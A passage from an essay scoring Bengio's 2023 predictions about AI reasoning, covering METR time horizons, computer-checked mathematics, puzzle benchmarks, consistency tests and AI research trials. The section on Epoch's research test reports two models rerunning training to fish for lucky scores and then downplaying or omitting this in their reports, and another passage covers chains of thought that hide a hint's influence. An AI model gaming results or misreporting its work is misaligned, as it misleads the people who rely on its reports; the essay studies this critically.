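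METR's figure is about 4 minutes for GPT-4, and at the start of 2026 it was about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

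METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's task length is 600 times GPT-4's, or a little over nine doublings in three and a half years.

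The newest figures are very rough. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The collection has since needed harder tasks, and most of the human times for those are estimates. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

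The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was at the bottom of that flat stretch, so roughly the first three of the nine doublings exaggerate how much the models improved, but the later ones are not inflated in this way.

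A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a claim about reliability. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's task length at that rate as 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12. The corresponding length at 80% success was 1 hour and 3 minutes.

Companies' own measurements are even less flattering. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to models. By Faisal's account, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas the chart would suggest six to nine hours. Naam, an author and investor, reconstructed the chart's side of the comparison from another index of benchmark scores, so the ratios are approximate. But OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also suggests that the chart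 overstates what models can do. In October, OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas a model that can do half of all week-long tasks should complete nearly all of them.

The growth since GPT-4 is enormous, but METR's tasks mostly had clear instructions and the necessary context, which real tasks often lack. The "working week" therefore applies only to well-specified tasks with a checkable result.

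The models have also improved at answering without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, reports tests of Astra on 37 sets of tasks, most of which allow only a single forward pass. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, so the testers had to add ten imaginary sets with longer tasks to get an estimate. Their rough guess is that Astra can do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without written steps. GPT-4 managed about 4 minutes on METR's tasks, even though it was free to write out its steps. The two collections differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to read claim (c) too strongly. Intuition kept improving after 2023, and some of that improvement probably came from scale.

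### Computer-checked mathematics

AI has also begun to contribute to research mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites computer-checked progress that OpenAI made with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It also cites a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

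In 2023, Bengio judged ChatGPT's reasoning by its three-digit arithmetic. A computer-checked proof of a new result is a much stricter test, because the computer rejects any proof with an invalid step and the model can't recall the result from its training text.

But Lean also finds mistakes, which is what GPT-4 was worst at. GPT-4 could repair most of its failed Blocksworld plans when a program told it what was wrong, but it could rarely find the mistake itself. With a checker, a model can fail thousands of times and still produce a correct proof. The progress on Navier–Stokes is therefore good evidence that AI can contribute to long and original reasoning, but much weaker evidence about how often it reasons correctly without a checker.

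### Longer puzzles and hidden reasons

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made the best-known case against reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested them on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the shortest puzzles and much better on medium ones, but both kinds scored zero on the longest. The reasoning models failed even when the prompt contained the method.

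A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. By LeCun's formula, a model that makes one uncorrected error per thousand moves would finish 7 discs 88% of the time and 10 discs 36% of the time. A small, constant error rate therefore explains some of the collapse, although the drop that Apple reported was steeper than the formula gives at this rate.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude. He pointed out that some of the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, and Apple had counted the models as failing them. When he asked models for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves, they could handle 15 discs.

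The point about impossible puzzles is correct. The program is a weaker reply, because Apple tested whether models could carry out a method, and a model can know a method without being able to do that, though few people would write out 32,767 moves by hand either. Apple's result is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable over very long calculations. But it is poor evidence of a permanent limit, because Gemini 3.1 Pro later rivalled the best conventional planners on problems far larger than those GPT-4 had failed.

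A different objection is that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought gave some other route to the answer. Similarly, the smaller Claude model added 36 and 59 by one method and then described another.

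A longer chain of thought would be no evidence of System 2 if the steps didn't help the model reach its answer. A model needs no steps to use a hint, because the hint gives the answer away. But no network of practical size can multiply two 15-digit numbers in one pass, and GPT-5's accuracy on long multiplications collapsed when it could hardly write anything. The chain of thought seems to help the model solve problems that need it, and to be an untrustworthy account of why the model gave its answer on problems that don't. As models learn to do more in a single pass, as Astra has, fewer problems will need a chain of thought.

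Bengio's criticism that language models could not examine their own thoughts has held up better than his criticism of their arithmetic. People are not very good at this kind of introspection either, and often invent reasons for choices they made on other grounds.

### Right once, or right every time

Claim (b) was about reliability, which most tests don't measure. A model that answers every question correctly half the time gets the same average score as a model that always answers the same half correctly. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the difference. It has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

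The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. In every group, those five could find a right answer within four tries. But when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the four-try score and the consistency score was 7.6 points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst.

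Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers the score. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. People would also lose points on the strict score. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so a model that scored 86% on them could do much better on ordinary questions.

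Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Seeing which mugs are steaming is a very clear case of System 1. By late 2026, the best models' most conspicuous failures on easy questions had moved from deliberation, which Bengio had said models lacked, to perception, which people do without thinking. Nobody in the 2023 debate had predicted this.

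The exam offers little evidence about the other things Bengio put under System 2. Only eight of its questions, in two groups, test cause and effect.

### Work without an answer key

For much of its training, a reasoning model gets its reward from a program that can check the answer. The METR update of November 2026 therefore included some tasks that no program can check. In one, models had to design a new test of AI that METR's researchers might use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

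Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. But there are few tasks of this kind, and their scores depend on human opinion, so it is too early to identify a trend.

Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models a harder assignment, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked each to invent a new way of training language models and to do all the work, from having the idea to analysing the results. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The standard for comparison was a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

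OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training, and 35% by a more generous measure. Even that gain seems to have come from copying known methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and then mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol didn't mention them.

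The training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of the human method, but neither model fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several bad results. So a shortage of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

A single published method is a narrow standard of comparison. It is also a demanding one, because journals and conferences mostly publish attempts that worked. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have produced nothing. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The two models' conduct is more informative about claim (b). Finding out whether an idea works requires an honest estimate of one's own uncertainty, the fourth item on Bengio's list, and training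 for high scores may even discourage it.

### What Bengio has written since

In July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, Bengio repeated his claim in a milder form. In his post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he agreed with sceptics that current dialogue systems "do not reason and plan as well as humans". He thought the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. But he noted that many people also reason badly and make things up, so the gap might be smaller than it looked. He said nobody could rule out that "some trick on top of current methods" would close it, but also that progress could stall for decades.

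Reasoning models learn from success and failure, as AlphaGo did. Unlike AlphaGo, R1 has no separate program that searches through a tree of possible continuations, so any searching it does happens in the text it writes.

In late 2024, after OpenAI released o1, Bengio wrote an article for the *Financial Times*, "AI can learn to think before it speaks". He described the lack of internal deliberation as one of AI's long-standing weaknesses, and thought there was now a chance that the field was close to bridging the gap to human-level reasoning. This is consistent with his 2023 claim but considerably less hedged.

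He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which brings together experts nominated by some 30 countries. The first full edition, in January 2025, included his note about o3, the successor to o1, because OpenAI had announced its results after the report was written. He considered those results much stronger than any earlier model's on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. The second edition, in February 2026, described the abilities of AI systems as "jagged" because they did some very hard tasks well but failed at some simple ones.

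Bengio co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, with Hendrycks, Song, Hinton's critic Gary Marcus and many others. The paper divides general intelligence into ten abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, and scores models out of 10 on each. GPT-5 scored 7 on reasoning about new problems, up from GPT-4's 0. Its overall score was 57 out of 100, compared with 27 for GPT-4.

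A score of zero is low for a model that solved a third of the Blocksworld problems in 2023, so the scale must be coarse. It is also a harsher judgment than Hinton's "simple reasoning" or Bengio's own in August 2023, when he saw apparent progress on System 2 in GPT-4. The size of the change is more informative than either score. Reasoning had one of the largest gains on the list, while both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

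Bengio kept the idea of a separate world model. In February 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions, and both would keep track of their own uncertainty. This is recognisably the design that he and Hu sketched in March 2023, but its purpose had changed from making AI reason reliably to making it safe, on the grounds that a system that only explains and predicts has no goals to pursue.

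### Scoring the forecasts

In his FAQ, Bengio called it "quite possible" that adding System 2 abilities to deep learning would improve it radically within a few years. On any reasonable reading, that came true. o1 came out fifteen months after the FAQ and R1 nineteen months after it, and scores on the AIME rose from about 10% to over 70%, a radical improvement. By November 2026, three years and five months after the FAQ, AI had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem.

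Bengio was partly right about the route. In the FAQ he suggested keeping the present kind of network and training it with a new objective, which is almost exactly how DeepSeek made R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not use the separate world model he had proposed in March 2023, or the generative flow networks his laboratory had spent years developing. It used a form of ordinary reinforcement learning, the method that had done worst in his group's own experiment of October 2023. Hu and his colleagues had blamed the reward for that result, not the method, and they were right, because ordinary reinforcement learning was good enough once a program that checked answers replaced GPT-J's unreliable ratings.

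Hinton told CBS in October 2023 that the models might well reason better than people within five years, or by October 2028. They have already done so for some time on problems with a checkable answer. GPT-4 beat most people on trick questions, o1 beat nearly everyone on competition mathematics, and by 2026 AI was contributing to research mathematics. The models have not yet reached that level on questions of judgement, if people are still better at scoring philosophical arguments and designing experiments. LeCun's prediction that models which write one token after another would disappear has about the same deadline and looks much less likely to come true.

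The outcome is consistent with both Bengio's view that an ingredient was missing and Hinton's view, as Bengio described it, that the necessary ingredients were probably known already. Bengio can argue that the missing ingredient was reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Hinton can answer that reinforcement learning was decades old, that chains of thought dated from 2022, and that somebody only had to combine them on a large enough scale.

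A forecast can also come true for reasons the forecaster did not have. Someone can correctly predict that a die will land on six without any good grounds for the prediction. Bengio's forecast is even harder to judge because "quite possible" fits a probability of 30% as well as one of 80%. A single correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, since someone who gets such questions right 60% of the time is only 1.2 times as likely to get this one right as someone tossing a coin.

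Two of the reasons Bengio gave in 2023 were the amount of money going into the field and how badly experts had underestimated its recent speed. Both were true, but they would have supported an equally confident forecast about household robots. His third reason, the progress of his own laboratory's method, was specific to deliberate, or "System 2", reasoning, but it turned out not to matter.

Better evidence was available in June 2023, but Bengio made little use of it in public. Worked examples in the prompt, search in the Game of 24 and OpenAI's model for judging reasoning steps had all produced large gains before his FAQ appeared. Someone who put these results together could have forecast large gains in mathematics and programming with some confidence, because a program can check the answers, and been much more cautious about everything else. Bengio's forecast did not make this distinction,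 which still shows in the performance of models in 2026.
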